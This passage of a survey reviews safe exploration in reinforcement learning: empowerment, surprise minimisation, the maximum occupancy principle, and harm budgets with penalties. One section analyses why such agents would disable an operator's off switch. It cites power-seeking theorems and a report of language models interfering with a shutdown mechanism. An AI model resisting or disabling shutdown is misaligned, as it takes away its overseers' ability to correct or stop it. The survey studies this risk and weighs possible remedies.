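where closeness is 1 at the target and falls towards 0 with distance. The number c sets the level of caution. The reward turns negative when V is below 1/c, so a lower c means that the agent needs more room to manoeuvre.

To estimate V, a simulator tries many possible movements from the agent's current position and speed and discards those that end in a collision. Speed matters because momentum leaves a drone flying fast towards a wall with fewer safe options than one hovering in the same place. Daubt and Redder suggest looking ahead for as long as the agent would need to stop from its top speed. If the period is too short, the estimate is a poor measure of danger, but if it is too long, every simulated path may end in a crash.

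They tested the method on a simulated drone that had to get past an obstacle and reach a target. Over 100 different layouts, the results were:

| Reward | Success rate | Average time to clear the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to target only | 82% | 6.56 s |
| With empowerment, c = 10 | 89% | 6.91 s |
| With empowerment, c = 1 | 92% | 7.77 s |
| With empowerment, c = 0.5 | 99% | 7.63 s |

The most cautious setting reduced failures from 18 to 1 and cut the time spent within 10 centimetres of an obstacle by about 86%, but clearing the obstacle took about 16% longer. In a separate maze, an agent with the empowerment term took a wide path to the goal, while one without it took a shorter, narrower path and collided more often.

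These improvements are large, but the baseline was weak, because the ordinary drone's only penalty for a collision was the end of the episode. Daubt and Redder did not compare their method with other safety methods, test for statistical significance or use a real drone. Their reward can also be negative in tight spaces, where crashing could in principle give a higher total reward than continuing, although the agent with the lowest c had the fewest failures.

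In both studies, the agent had a goal to reach. The results show that empowerment can make travel safer but somewhat slower, not that a curious agent would continue to explore. An empowerment term discourages the agent from entering a narrow tunnel, even if the walls are harmless and the tunnel is the only way to an unexplored room.

### Other agents as a source of danger

Empowerment also affects how an agent behaves around others. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, Salge, Glackin and Polani simulated two round agents moving on a flat surface. At each step, the first agent chose whichever of five possible turns led to the highest empowerment over the following four steps. The second agent either moved in a straight line, which the first could predict, or turned at random.

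The first agent usually collided with the predictable agent, but collided with the unpredictable one on only three of its simulated paths. Collisions did no damage, since the agents bounced off each other. The first agent kept away from the unpredictable agent because bumping into it made the first agent's own future position harder to control. After bumping into the predictable agent, it was still largely in control of where it went next.

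In some positions, a collision increased empowerment. Two overlapping agents pushed each other apart, and the first agent could use the extra speed to reach more places. Salge and colleagues point out that the agent would avoid all collisions if collisions broke its motors. A designer could produce the same behaviour by changing the agent's model so that it expects to break down after a collision, even if it would not.

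An agent that avoids hazards this way protects its own control rather than the other agent. Belikov notes that an agent's empowerment can stay high when others behave in a regular or submissive way. A robot might therefore keep its distance from an unpredictable child but push past an adult whose movements it can predict.

Avoidance can also prevent the agent from learning. If the other agent seems unpredictable only because the first agent models it poorly, spending time with it could improve the model and increase empowerment later. Salge and colleagues suggest that an agent might accept the temporary loss of control if it planned far enough ahead. They did not test this, and the agent would first have to know which behaviour it could learn to predict and which was truly random.

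### Minimising surprise

An agent can also seek stability directly. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents to prefer familiar states. The agent keeps an estimate p of how likely each state is, based on what it has seen so far in the current episode, and receives the reward

r(s) = log p(s).

This is roughly a novelty reward with the sign reversed, so unfamiliar states give the agent the lowest reward. The agent also accounts for how its actions will change p, so it can accept unfamiliar states for a while if they lead to more stable ones. In the paper's example, a robot standing outdoors experiences all kinds of weather. Building a shelter is unfamiliar at first, but conditions inside are much more predictable.

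The method works best in unstable environments, where surprising things happen even if the agent does nothing. In Tetris, new blocks keep falling and soon fill the board. The SMiRL agent learned to clear rows, which kept the board in a familiar state, and eventually played almost perfectly with no deaths. Novelty-seeking agents created increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, the SMiRL agent learned to avoid fireballs.

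The contrast was clearest in simulations of a humanoid robot. When the robot started out sliding towards a cliff, the SMiRL agent learned to brace itself against the ground and stop at the edge. It also learned to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. Novelty-seeking agents jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal, because there are many ways to fall.

In a quiet environment, an agent can minimise surprise by doing nothing. Berseth and colleagues measured how varied an agent's states were under SMiRL, novelty seeking and random actions. Compared with random play, novelty seeking raised this measure by only 1.5 in Tetris, while SMiRL lowered it by 11.9. In Berzerk, an Atari maze game, novelty seeking raised it by 17.2 and SMiRL lowered it by only 2.9. The researchers expected SMiRL to perform poorly on most Atari games, where little happens unless the player acts.

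Even in an unstable environment, the agent may need curiosity to find safety. In a maze called Haunted House, enemies chased the agent, which could escape through doors that changed position in each episode. An agent trained with SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach the safe room. With a novelty bonus added, the agent learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early on in return for much less later. A novelty bonus also helped the humanoid stay on a moving treadmill for longer. The novelty bonus compares a state with everything the agent has seen during training, while SMiRL compares it only with the current episode, so the two rewards do not simply cancel out.

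Surprise minimisation does not inherently penalise death. With logarithms to base 2, a living agent that sees 16 equally common states receives an average reward of −4 per step. If a dead agent kept receiving rewards for the same blank screen, the screen would become more familiar and the reward would rise towards 0. SMiRL therefore protects an agent when danger produces unusual observations, as falls and explosions do, but not when death is quiet and predictable.

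### One reward for seeking and avoiding surprise

Since novelty seeking suits quiet environments and surprise minimisation suits unstable ones, some earlier methods switched between the two. This means that the agent's reward can change even when the environment does not, which makes learning harder. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, instead propose a single objective, which they call PRIME:

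value of an action = expected information gain − λ × remaining randomness.

While the agent is still learning how an action works, the first term can outweigh the second, which penalises randomness, and encourage the agent to explore. Once it has nothing more to learn, only the penalty remains, and it prefers actions with predictable results. λ sets the strength of this preference. In practice, the agent estimates how much it has left to learn mainly from how often it has tried each action.

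PRIME was tested on two small grids, with 15 training runs on each. In one, the agent could catch butterflies that moved at random. In the other, it had to find the exit of a maze where nothing else moved. PRIME caught an average of 3.47 butterflies per episode, compared with 2.71 for SMiRL and 2.29 for random movement. At its best during training, PRIME reached the maze exit in 79% of episodes, while SMiRL reached it in only 1%. PRIME could therefore do well in both kinds of environment with the same settings.

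PRIME's advantage over existing novelty rewards is less clear. Random network distillation caught 3.26 butterflies and peaked at 100% success in the maze. PRIME's success rate in the maze fell to about 4% by the end of training. Furutanpey and Dustdar had expected a decline, because the agent has no reason to keep visiting the exit once it has learned how the maze works.

Neither grid contained a hazard. PRIME's objective would discourage an agent from walking on slippery ice, but it does not penalise stepping into lava when the result is certain. Once the agent has learned everything it can, being dead is worth 0 because nothing random happens after death, while staying alive in a partly random world has a negative value. So combining curiosity with a preference for predictability does not by itself give an agent a reason to survive.

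### Staying in control without learning

An agent that survives by staying in control may also stop learning, even where there is no danger. In the alarm example from Viteri and colleagues, empowerment favours playing with the machine's display over inspecting the machine, although inspecting it provides strictly more information.

The display and the alarm take turns to produce an observation. When it is the display's turn, an agent that chose play can pick one of two digits, which gives 1 bit of empowerment. After inspection the display is off and gives none. It has no influence over the alarm, so the alarm's turn gives 0 bits. If the agent inspects with probability s, its average empowerment is

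(1 − s) / 2 bits per step.

The best policy is never to inspect, even though in the worst case the agent's answer about whether the alarm will ever ring is then no better than a coin toss.

Rewards for novelty and prediction error can lead to the same choice. The colour on the display is random, so the agent can never predict it perfectly and keeps being rewarded for surprise. The display also keeps producing varied observations, whereas the inspected machine shows almost the same thing at every step.

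The maximum occupancy principle rewards varied actions and states whether or not the agent controls them, and it can also lead an agent to miss useful information. In a separate example, an agent following any policy that maximised this reward checked an unknown fact only one-third of the time. Viteri and colleagues studied policies that maximise each reward exactly, so these failures come from the rewards and not from poor training. These examples do not show how often the problem occurs in ordinary environments.

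A low death rate is therefore no evidence that an empowerment-seeking agent is still exploring well. Information gain has a better theoretical guarantee. Viteri and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability, a policy that explores strictly better than another has higher total undiscounted information gain. The guarantee does not cover whether the agent survives.

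## Maximising future paths: survival as a by-product of keeping options open

An agent that seeks empowerment tends to stay wherever it has the most control. The maximum occupancy principle (MOP) instead rewards an agent for using its options. The agent seeks to vary its behaviour as much as it can over the long run, which death would prevent, so it avoids death without any reward for surviving.

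### The objective

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues start from the idea that an agent occupies more of the space of possible futures when it does something improbable. They look for a measure that is higher for less probable steps, changes smoothly with probability and adds up along a path. They prove that the only such measure is −k ln p, where p is the probability of the step and k is a positive constant. The average of −ln p over all possible steps is the entropy.

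An agent's future can vary because the agent chooses different actions or because the same action has different results. MOP gives these two sources of variety the weights α and β:

V(s) = expected sum over t of γ^t [ α H(A | s_t) + β H(S′ | s_t, a_t) ].

The first term is the entropy of the agent's choice of action. The second is the entropy of the next state once the agent has chosen. An agent that picks evenly among four actions collects α ln 4, or about 1.39α, at each step. If each action has two equally likely next states, the agent collects a further β ln 2, or about 0.69β.

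As with any discounted reward, the value of a state is what the agent collects now plus the discounted value of what follows. This gives the Bellman equation:

V(s) = α H(A | s) + Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a), where

Q(s, a) = β H(S′ | s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a, and the sums run over actions and next states. Q is the value of an action apart from the variety the agent gains by choosing unpredictably. The agent would like to favour actions with a high Q, but always taking the best one would reduce the entropy of its choices to zero. Maximising V, with the probabilities adding up to 1, gives the best compromise:

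π*(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) / α ) / Z(s), and V*(s) = α ln Z(s),

where Z(s) is the sum of exp( Q(s, a) / α ) over all available actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that these equations have only one solution, and that a computer can find it by starting from any guess and updating the values repeatedly.

Under this policy, an action becomes exponentially less likely as its value falls, but its probability never reaches zero. When β is 0, as in most of the experiments, α has no effect on behaviour, because doubling it doubles every value and leaves the policy unchanged. The only setting left to adjust is then the discount factor γ.

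### How strongly the agent avoids death

In this model, a dead agent has only one action, doing nothing, which always has the same result. Both entropies are therefore zero at every later step, so the value of being dead is also zero. Because no state can have a negative value, death is the worst possible state even though it carries no penalty.

How much worse it is depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Take an agent with α = 1 and β = 0 in a state with four actions. Three lead back to the same state and the fourth is fatal. Each safe action contributes exp(γV) to Z, which equals Z^γ because V = ln Z. The fatal action contributes exp(0) = 1, so

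Z = 3Z^γ + 1,

and the agent takes the fatal action with probability 1/Z.

| Discount factor γ | Chance of taking the fatal action at each step | Average number of steps until death |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.2% | 11 |
| 0.9 | 1 in about 59,000 | about 59,000 |
| 0.99 | 1 in about 5 × 10^47 | about 5 × 10^47 |

With γ = 0.5, the agent gives little weight to the future it would lose, and it soon kills itself. With γ = 0.9, it looks safe in a short test but has about an 82% chance of dying within 100,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, it will in practice never take the fatal action. The agent's motive to survive is therefore not absolute, and it strengthens as the agent gives more weight to the future.

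The ledge example shows the same softness. Suppose the units in the two rooms measure future entropy, with α = 1. The agent then crosses with probability

1 / (1 + exp( 5 − 20(1 − p) )).

At p = 0.75, where an ordinary reward-maximising agent is indifferent, this agent tries to cross half the time. It still tries 1.8% of the time at p = 0.95 and 0.7% of the time when the fall is certain. Larger stakes would make these mistakes rarer. If both rooms were worth ten times as much, the agent would try to cross with a probability of about 2 × 10^−22 when the fall is certain.

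### Surviving without settling down

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared MOP with an agent that received a reward of 1 for each step it stayed alive. Such an agent tends to repeat whatever is safest. To give it some variety, they made it act at random on a fixed share of its steps. They set that share so that both agents lived equally long on average, which let them compare how much each agent did in that time.

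In the first test, the agents moved through four connected rooms, each with food in one corner. They lost one unit of energy per step and died at zero. The MOP agent stored energy and used it to reach all four rooms. It covered the whole arena unless each meal was small. When its energy ran low, it headed for food with almost no variation. The survival-rewarded agent took random actions on 45% of its steps but spent most of its time near one food source. An agent that moved only at random starved before it had seen much of the arena.

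The second test added a predator. The agent was a mouse with a safe home and one food source, and a cat chased it around an obstacle. The MOP mouse often lured the cat around the obstacle, then ate while the food was unguarded. It circled in both directions about equally often. The survival-rewarded mouse did the same, but up to 90% of its circuits were clockwise. When well fed, the MOP mouse ran from the cat, but when close to starving it risked capture to reach the food.

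In the third test, the agent had to balance a pole on a cart. It died if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the end of its track. The survival-rewarded agent kept the pole almost upright, as far as possible from both dangers. The MOP agent swung the pole over a wide range of angles and sometimes came close to the edge of the track. Even when the survival-rewarded agent took enough random actions to match the MOP agent's lifetime, its movements were much less varied than the MOP agent's.

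Finally, they trained a simulated four-legged robot, which died if its body touched the ground or rose too high. The MOP robot learned to walk, jump and spin without any reward for doing so. It travelled much further from its starting point than the robot rewarded for survival, which spent long periods almost stationary. When the researchers added an energy supply and a food source, the MOP robot reached the food sooner.

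MOP does better here because it varies its behaviour where variety is safe. An agent that acts at random on a fixed share of its steps is as likely to do so beside a cliff as in an open field. But the comparison is a weak test of exploration, since an agent rewarded only for living has no reason to go anywhere. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also compared MOP with empowerment, but not with an agent that seeks novelty.

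In every test except the robot's, the agent planned with a complete model of its environment, including which states were fatal. The robot had to learn, but it could fall over and start again during three million steps of training. The experiments show that an agent can behave in varied ways while avoiding hazards it knows about, but they don't show that it can discover hazards safely. Varied behaviour also doesn't guarantee learning, as Viteri and colleagues' example of the rarely checked fact showed.

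### When randomness becomes attractive

Raising β makes the agent value unpredictable results as well as varied choices. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this by making one of the four rooms noisy, so that any action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Agents with a higher β spent more time in the noisy room, while those with more foresight spent less because they could not count on reaching food from there.

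A short calculation shows why this attraction can be deadly. Suppose that one room is safe and predictable, and that in another each action has two equally likely results. The agent picks evenly among four actions in both. With α = β = 1, the noisy room pays 1.5 times as much entropy per step. If it also carries a risk q of death at each step, and the small amount of entropy in the risk itself is ignored, the agent prefers it whenever

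1.5 / (1 − γ(1 − q)) > 1 / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, the agent accepts a risk of up to about 0.5% per step, and at that maximum it survives 200 steps on average. With γ = 0.999, it accepts up to about 0.05%. With β = 0, the agent gets no value from the noise and accepts no extra risk.

The cart-and-pole experiments showed this trade-off. In one version, the agent's pushes sometimes failed on the right half of the track. Agents with β = 0 avoided that side more as failures became more common. Agents with a higher β spent more time there, and in some settings they survived for much less time. Agents with β = 1 were most attracted to that side at an intermediate failure rate, because a push that always fails is as predictable as one that always works.

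Noise was less harmful to the four-legged robot. In one half of its arena, noise disturbed its movements strongly enough to risk a fall. Robots with a low β avoided that half and robots with a higher β moved towards it, but almost all of them survived nearly to the end of their 1,000-step episodes. Seeking randomness therefore shortens an agent's life only if the agent cannot cope with the noise it finds.

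### What the model counts as death

MOP's protection depends on how the model represents death. Suppose that in the four-action example the dead agent could still choose among four actions that did nothing. With β = 0, it would go on collecting ln 4 per step, as it would in a safe room. The living agent would then take the fatal action a quarter of the time. Empowerment does not have this weakness, because it counts only actions that change what happens next.

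Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues demonstrate a similar failure. They changed the reward to measure how evenly the agent chose among its available actions, regardless of how many there were. A dead agent with one action then scored as well as a living agent with nine. The resulting agent moved at random and died very quickly.

Kiefer objects more broadly that an agent that only maximised entropy should find death attractive, because death physically breaks down the boundary between an organism and its surroundings and leaves remains that are more disordered than the living body. In Kiefer's view, the agent survives in the experiments because the designer has already divided the world into an agent with actions and an environment with states, and this division acts as a hidden constraint.

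The experimental results still stand, but this limits what they show about survival. The agent's aversion to death follows from how the designer chose to represent death, and a different representation can weaken or remove that aversion. For example, a robot that treats a burnt-out motor as another source of unpredictable movement could be drawn towards breaking the motor.

### Acting on uncertain beliefs

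Kiefer also questions whether MOP agents would do as well in less predictable environments. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends MOP to agents that cannot see everything relevant to their survival. Its agent lives on a five-by-five grid with food sources in two opposite corners. Each source fills and empties at random, and the agent has to visit a source to find out whether it holds food.

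The agent keeps a belief b, which gives the probability that each source is full. It updates b after every observation and plans over its belief as well as its position and energy. With β = 0, the value becomes

V*(s, b) = ln Σ exp( γ × expected V*(s′, b′) ),

where the sum runs over actions. A state with no energy still has a value of zero, whatever the agent believes. In the experiments, the agent explored widely when it had more than about half of its maximum energy and headed for food when it had less.

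Mylonas and Moreno-Bote compared the path-maximising agent with one based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience. An active inference agent has built-in preferences for certain states, and it chooses actions that should lead to those states and to clear observations. In this comparison, it preferred all living states equally and had a low preference for starvation. A separate setting controlled how strictly it followed its best plan.

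At the setting where the two agents lived for a similar time and varied their actions about equally, they still behaved differently:

| | MOP | Active inference |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between food sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time spent on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time spent two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

The active inference agent lived much longer when it followed its plan strictly, surviving for an average of about 4,900 steps at the strictest setting and about 540 at the loosest. However, at the strictest setting it spent 99.8% of its time at one food source. MOP explored more for a given lifespan, while active inference let the designer extend the agent's life by accepting less exploration.

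The result depends partly on the penalty Mylonas and Moreno-Bote assigned to death for the active inference agent. They chose 100 because it gave an agent that both survived and explored, although the preferences they had given the agent implied a penalty of about 1,382. With the higher penalty, the agent lived much longer but covered less of the grid. With no penalty, the looser settings produced agents that preferred starving to being well fed.

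Mylonas and Moreno-Bote present the lack of such a setting as an advantage of MOP, since there is no such setting to tune. But a designer who finds the agent too reckless then has little to adjust apart from its foresight. The agent in the experiment was unsure where the food was, but it knew the rules by which food appeared and disappeared and knew that running out of energy was fatal, so the experiment does not test an agent that is unsure which states are deadly.

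### An off switch is also an absorbing state

The main objection to MOP as a safety mechanism is that it gives the agent the same reason to avoid being switched off by its operators as to avoid lava. Once switched off, the agent has no actions and no varied future, so being off has a value of zero. Replacing the fatal action in the four-action example with an off switch would not change the calculation, because the objective does not distinguish an accident from a deliberate shutdown.

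The agent also has a reason to stop other people from using the switch. Suppose it always has four harmless actions, but at each step there is a 1% chance that an operator turns it off for good. It has one opportunity to disable the switch. With α = 1 and β = 0, its value is

ln 4 / (1 − γ) if it disables the switch, and ln 4 / (1 − 0.99γ) if it does not.

With γ = 0.9, these values are about 13.9 and 12.7, and the agent disables the switch 74% of the time. With γ = 0.99, they are about 139 and 70, and the odds in favour of disabling it are more than 10^29 to 1. The high γ that makes the agent reliable around lava therefore also makes it almost certain to resist shutdown.

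Other agents can have the same incentive. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proved that, under certain conditions, the best policies for most reward functions keep the agent's options open, including by avoiding shutdown. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that the argument depends on modelling shutdown as an absorbing state. Entering that state rules out every other future, so only a rather particular reward function makes shutdown the best choice.

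Resisting shutdown is only a tendency in an ordinary agent, because a designer can write a reward that favours switching off. MOP always gives shutdown the lowest possible value. A designer could raise that value by hand, but would have to identify the off state in the agent's model and decide how much it should be worth. The agent would press its own off switch as often as it took any other action if shutdown were worth exactly as much as carrying on, and would resist again if it were worth much less.

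The evidence for the objection is mostly mathematical. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* cautions that trained agents rarely find the best policy and that many real tasks hide part of the state. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) extends the argument to trained agents in new situations. It considers goals that fit the agent's training equally well, and swaps the shutdown reward with that of each of n states the agent could keep revisiting. Under its simplifying assumptions, the agent avoids shutdown for at least n out of every n + 1 of these goals, or 90% if n is 9.

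There is some evidence of similar behaviour in language models, though these are not MOP agents. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which some leading models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. The unfinished task gave those models a reason to keep running. The same paper warns that, in its own tests, a model's choice to keep running does not demonstrate a motive to preserve itself. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave none of their agents an off switch, so the prediction for MOP comes from the equations.

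One possible answer is to train agents to show no preference between longer and shorter runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes grid-world agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to be both neutral in this way and useful. In these grids, pressing a button delays shutdown. An agent is fully neutral if it brings about each possible run length equally often. The trained agents came close to this and were almost as useful as possible.

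Neutrality of this kind conflicts with MOP, under which a longer life is better because it allows more variety. If falling into lava only ends the run early, an agent that is neutral about run length may also have no reason to avoid the lava either. A curious robot needs to treat the two endings differently, and neither approach does this without further information about which is which.

### Whether mortality can lead to care

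Christov-Moore and colleagues see a drive to survive as a possible foundation for safety. They argue that agents which can be damaged and die will learn to take irreversible harm seriously, because they have to avoid it themselves. Such agents may also come to depend on others to keep their own options open, which would give them a reason to protect those others. The researchers also suggest that a machine with no stake in the world could be more dangerous and harder for people to understand.

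The paper acknowledges that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction, but argues that vulnerable agents may be more willing to accept correction because they share priorities with people. This is a hypothesis. The paper contains no experiments of its own, but cites two sets of results on how agents treat others.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested an agent that could open or close a fence around a randomly moving pet. With β = 0, the agent left the fence open about half the time, because operating it was one more way to vary its actions. With β = 1, it left the fence open almost all the time, because a free pet made the future less predictable. The agent gave up some variety in its own actions to increase the pet's, which the researchers describe as a basic form of altruism.

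The experiment gives little support to the argument from mortality, because neither the agent nor the pet could die. The agent also valued the pet's unpredictability rather than its welfare. It would have had the same reason to open the fence for a toy that rolled about at random, and no reason to close it to keep the pet out of danger.

The other evidence comes from *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), which trained agents to keep their own energy at a healthy level. In the simplest test, one agent had food and could either eat it or pass it to a partner that had no other supply. At every step, each agent's energy had a 10% chance of running low, and the episode ended if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row.

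An agent that looked after only its own energy rarely shared, even though its partner's collapse ended the episode for both. Being able to see the partner's energy level did not help. Sharing appeared only when Yoshida and Man added half of the partner's need to the agent's own:

agent's need = own need + 0.5 × partner's need.

With this change, the agents kept each other alive for long periods. Those that could also see their partner's energy learned to pass food when the partner needed it, while the others passed it with less regard for need.

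The results were similar when the agent had to carry food across a small grid and judge its partner's condition from outward signs. Agents that could read the signs but did not share the partner's need kept the pair alive for about 350 steps. Agents that shared the need lasted about 2,100 steps, and agents that did both lasted 2,600 to 2,800.

In these experiments, the agents helped because the researchers had built the partner's needs into the agents' drive. Vulnerability and the need for self-maintenance were not enough to produce care. Long-lived agents in a richer world might learn that helping others protects their own future, as Christov-Moore and colleagues propose, but Yoshida and Man did not test this. They also did not test shutdown. An agent that shares its partner's hunger could have an additional reason to resist being switched off while the partner still needs food.

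## Harm budgets and penalties added to an intrinsic reward

A designer can measure harm separately instead of relying on a drive that happens to favour survival. The designer can then limit the expected harm from exploration, or subtract a penalty for harm from the agent's intrinsic reward. Both methods can count harm that doesn't reduce the agent's own options, such as damage to someone else's property.

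### A budget for expected harm

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c and a budget d to the usual model. With an intrinsic reward r as the objective, the agent looks for the policy that

maximises E[ Σ γ^t r_t ] subject to E[ Σ γ^t c_t ] ≤ d.

E is the average over everything that could happen under the policy. A common cost, given as an example in *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024), is 1 in a harmful state and 0 elsewhere. If the agent incurs this cost only once, when it dies, and the sum has no discounting, its expected cost equals its probability of death. A budget of 0.01 then allows a 1% chance of dying.

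When costs are discounted, a policy that is certain to kill the agent can stay within the budget if the death comes late enough. With γ = 0.99, a death at step 459 has a discounted cost of just under 0.01, so the policy meets a budget of 0.01.

### A penalty and a budget on the ledge

The simplest alternative to a budget is a fixed penalty D for dying. In the ledge example, the agent then crosses whenever

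20(1 − p) − Dp > 5, which means p < 15 / (20 + D).

Lowering the accepted risk from 75% to 1% requires a penalty of 1,480 units, or 74 times the reward in the far room. Under the same penalty, the agent accepts more risk when the reward is larger. If the far room held 200 units, it would accept a risk of up to 11.6%. This makes the penalty hard to set, because a designer can't easily predict how much novelty or information the agent will expect to find in a new place.

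A budget limits the risk directly. Suppose the chance of slipping is 10% and the budget is 1%. Always crossing earns 18 units on average but exceeds the budget tenfold. The best policy is to cross one time in ten, which gives

chance of death = 0.1 × 10% = 1%, and
average reward = 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 18 = 6.3 units.

The agent meets the budget by, in effect, choosing at random whether to cross. Each crossing still carries a 10% risk of death.

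The best policies in CMDPs are often random in this way. Moldovan and Abbeel found that following them sometimes led to random walks that explored inefficiently, so they made the agent take the safest action its policy proposed. On the ledge, that agent would always stay in the safe room and earn 5 units instead of 6.3.

### How the multiplier turns a budget into a price

The Lagrangian method replaces the budget with an adjustable penalty. The agent maximises

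expected intrinsic reward − λ × (expected cost − d),

where the multiplier λ is an exchange rate between reward and risk. If the reward is information gain in bits, then at λ = 130 the agent accepts an extra percentage point of risk only for at least 1.3 bits. The algorithm finds λ by repeating three steps:

1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the algorithm estimates the expected cost.
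2. The algorithm adds η × (expected cost − d) to λ, where η is a step size, and sets λ to zero if the result is negative. The multiplier rises while the agent is over budget and falls while it is under.
3. The algorithm improves the policy using the new value of λ.

On the ledge with a 10% risk, crossing is worth 18 − 0.1λ and staying is worth 5, so the agent always crosses until λ reaches 130 and never crosses once λ is above it. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 100 and each round consists of 100 simulated attempts. While the agent crosses, its risk of death exceeds the budget by 0.09, so λ rises by 9 per round. λ passes 130 after 15 rounds, and by then the agent has died about 150 times.

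The agent then stays in the safe room while λ falls by 1 per round. Once λ drops below 130, the agent crosses for one round and λ jumps back up. In the long run, it crosses in one round out of ten, so its average risk is exactly 1%. But it never uses the best policy, since it takes no risk in nine rounds and ten times the allowed risk in the tenth.

Fixing λ at 130 doesn't solve the problem, because crossing and staying are then equally good and the agent may mix them in any proportion. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows the same thing in a two-action problem. At the critical penalty, the best policies range from never taking the risky action to always taking it, and only one of them both meets the budget and earns the most reward.

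The multiplier λ rises only after the agent has exceeded its harm budget. If an agent with one life estimated harm only from its own experience, λ would stay at 0 until the fall that killed it.

A budget enforced this way usually holds only once training is over. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) notes that a widely used Lagrangian algorithm finds a safe policy by the end of training but may be unsafe before then. Keeping the agent safe while it learns requires further knowledge, such as a safe seed.

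### Exploring within a budget

Yang and colleagues move the dangerous learning to a simulator or laboratory, where they train a "guide" whose mistakes do no serious harm. The guide has a cost budget and no task, and its main reward is the distance between each state and the next. They added this reward because an agent can act very randomly and still cover little ground. The guide then collects the first data in the real environment, while a "student" learns the task, partly by imitating the guide.

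A guide that is safe in training is provably also safe in the real environment if it is expected to cause the same harm there and the harm budget is no smaller. In experiments, the student learned faster than one starting from scratch, without exceeding its budget. However, the budget covers a whole episode, so it still allows a few unsafe actions. These may be acceptable if the robot only scrapes a wall, but not if it falls off a ledge.

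Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, tackle the swings in the multiplier. Their agent tries to spread its visits as evenly as it can over all states and actions, which means maximising the entropy of the visits. Earlier guarantees for this problem covered only the average over all the policies used in training, so one policy's overspending could cancel out another's caution, as on the ledge. Wolf and colleagues replace the multiplier with a penalty on the square of any overspending:

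entropy − β × [ max(0, expected cost − d) ]².

If the ledge agent used this penalty with β = 65,000 and its usual reward in place of entropy, it would have only one best policy. It would cross 11% of the time and have a 1.1% chance of death. The agent always exceeds its harm budget slightly, but by less as β grows.

The researchers compared their method with a tuned multiplier method in a small grid world and in a simulation where a cart had to swing up a pole without leaving a short stretch of track. They checked the policies from the last part of training:

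| Share of late policies that | Squared penalty | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeded the grid budget by at most 0.1 | 97% | 65% |
| Exceeded the grid budget by at most 0.01 | 92% | 51% |
| Exceeded the cart budget by at most 0.1 | 97% | 70% |
| Exceeded the cart budget by at most 0.01 | 94% | 53% |
| Kept the pole swung up for more than 60 steps | 86% | 42% |

In the grid, the agent explored almost as evenly as one with no budget. Raising β beyond what the budget required mainly slowed learning. Training took about 2,200 rounds with β = 0.005 and about 10,000 with β = 100.

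Wolf and colleagues also prove that, in finite environments and under some technical conditions, the final policy comes within any chosen tolerance of both the best entropy and the budget. The number of trial runs their proof requires grows roughly with the sixth power of the precision, so halving the tolerance requires about 64 times as many. They expect fewer to be enough in practice. The result is stronger than guarantees about averages over training, but it still concerns expected harm and does not limit the harm done while the agent learns.

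### Budgets for teams of agents

A strict budget can also stop agents from exploring at all. *Entropy Seeking Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024) introduced ESC-MARL, an early attempt to prevent this in teams. It was tested on eight simulated rovers that scored only when three or four of them reached a point of interest together. The algorithm grouped similar observations and gave a rover a novelty reward of 1/n the nth time it met an observation from the same group in an episode. A multiplier penalised collisions. The rovers collided about half as often as a team with no collision limit and scored about as well.

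A follow-up, *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2024), tested the idea in a wider range of tasks. In some, agents with a collision limit but no novelty reward learned to stand still, which avoided collisions but failed the task. Agents with the novelty reward found ways to move that were safe and useful. They could still collide during training, and the limit applied to their expected number of collisions.

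Rewarding random actions worked less well than rewarding new observations. With six rovers and a tight collision limit, agents given a bonus for random actions could not meet the limit, their multipliers kept growing, and they scored worst of the three types tested. This bonus encourages a rover to move at random even when it is next to another rover. A rover rewarded for new observations can seek new places without doing this.

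### When a finite penalty is enough

Penalties are difficult to use on the ledge because the budget allows some risk. If the budget allows no risk, the agent only has to stay in the viable set, the states from which it can avoid hazards forever. A fixed penalty can then be enough.

Massiani and colleagues prove that there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy that starts in the viable set stays there and earns as much as any safe policy can. The proof assumes that every action has a predictable result, that rewards are bounded, and that an agent that leaves the viable set fails within some maximum number of steps, T.

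If the reward at each step lies between 0 and R, their formula implies that any penalty above the following value is enough:

[ R(1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + R/γ ] / γ^T.

The part in square brackets is a limit on what the agent could gain by leaving the viable set and collecting rewards until it fails. Dividing by γ^T makes up for the delay before the penalty arrives. With R = 1, the values are:

| Discount factor γ | Failure at once (T = 0) | Failure within 10 steps | Failure within 50 steps |
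|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 23 | 2,147 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 13 | 68 |

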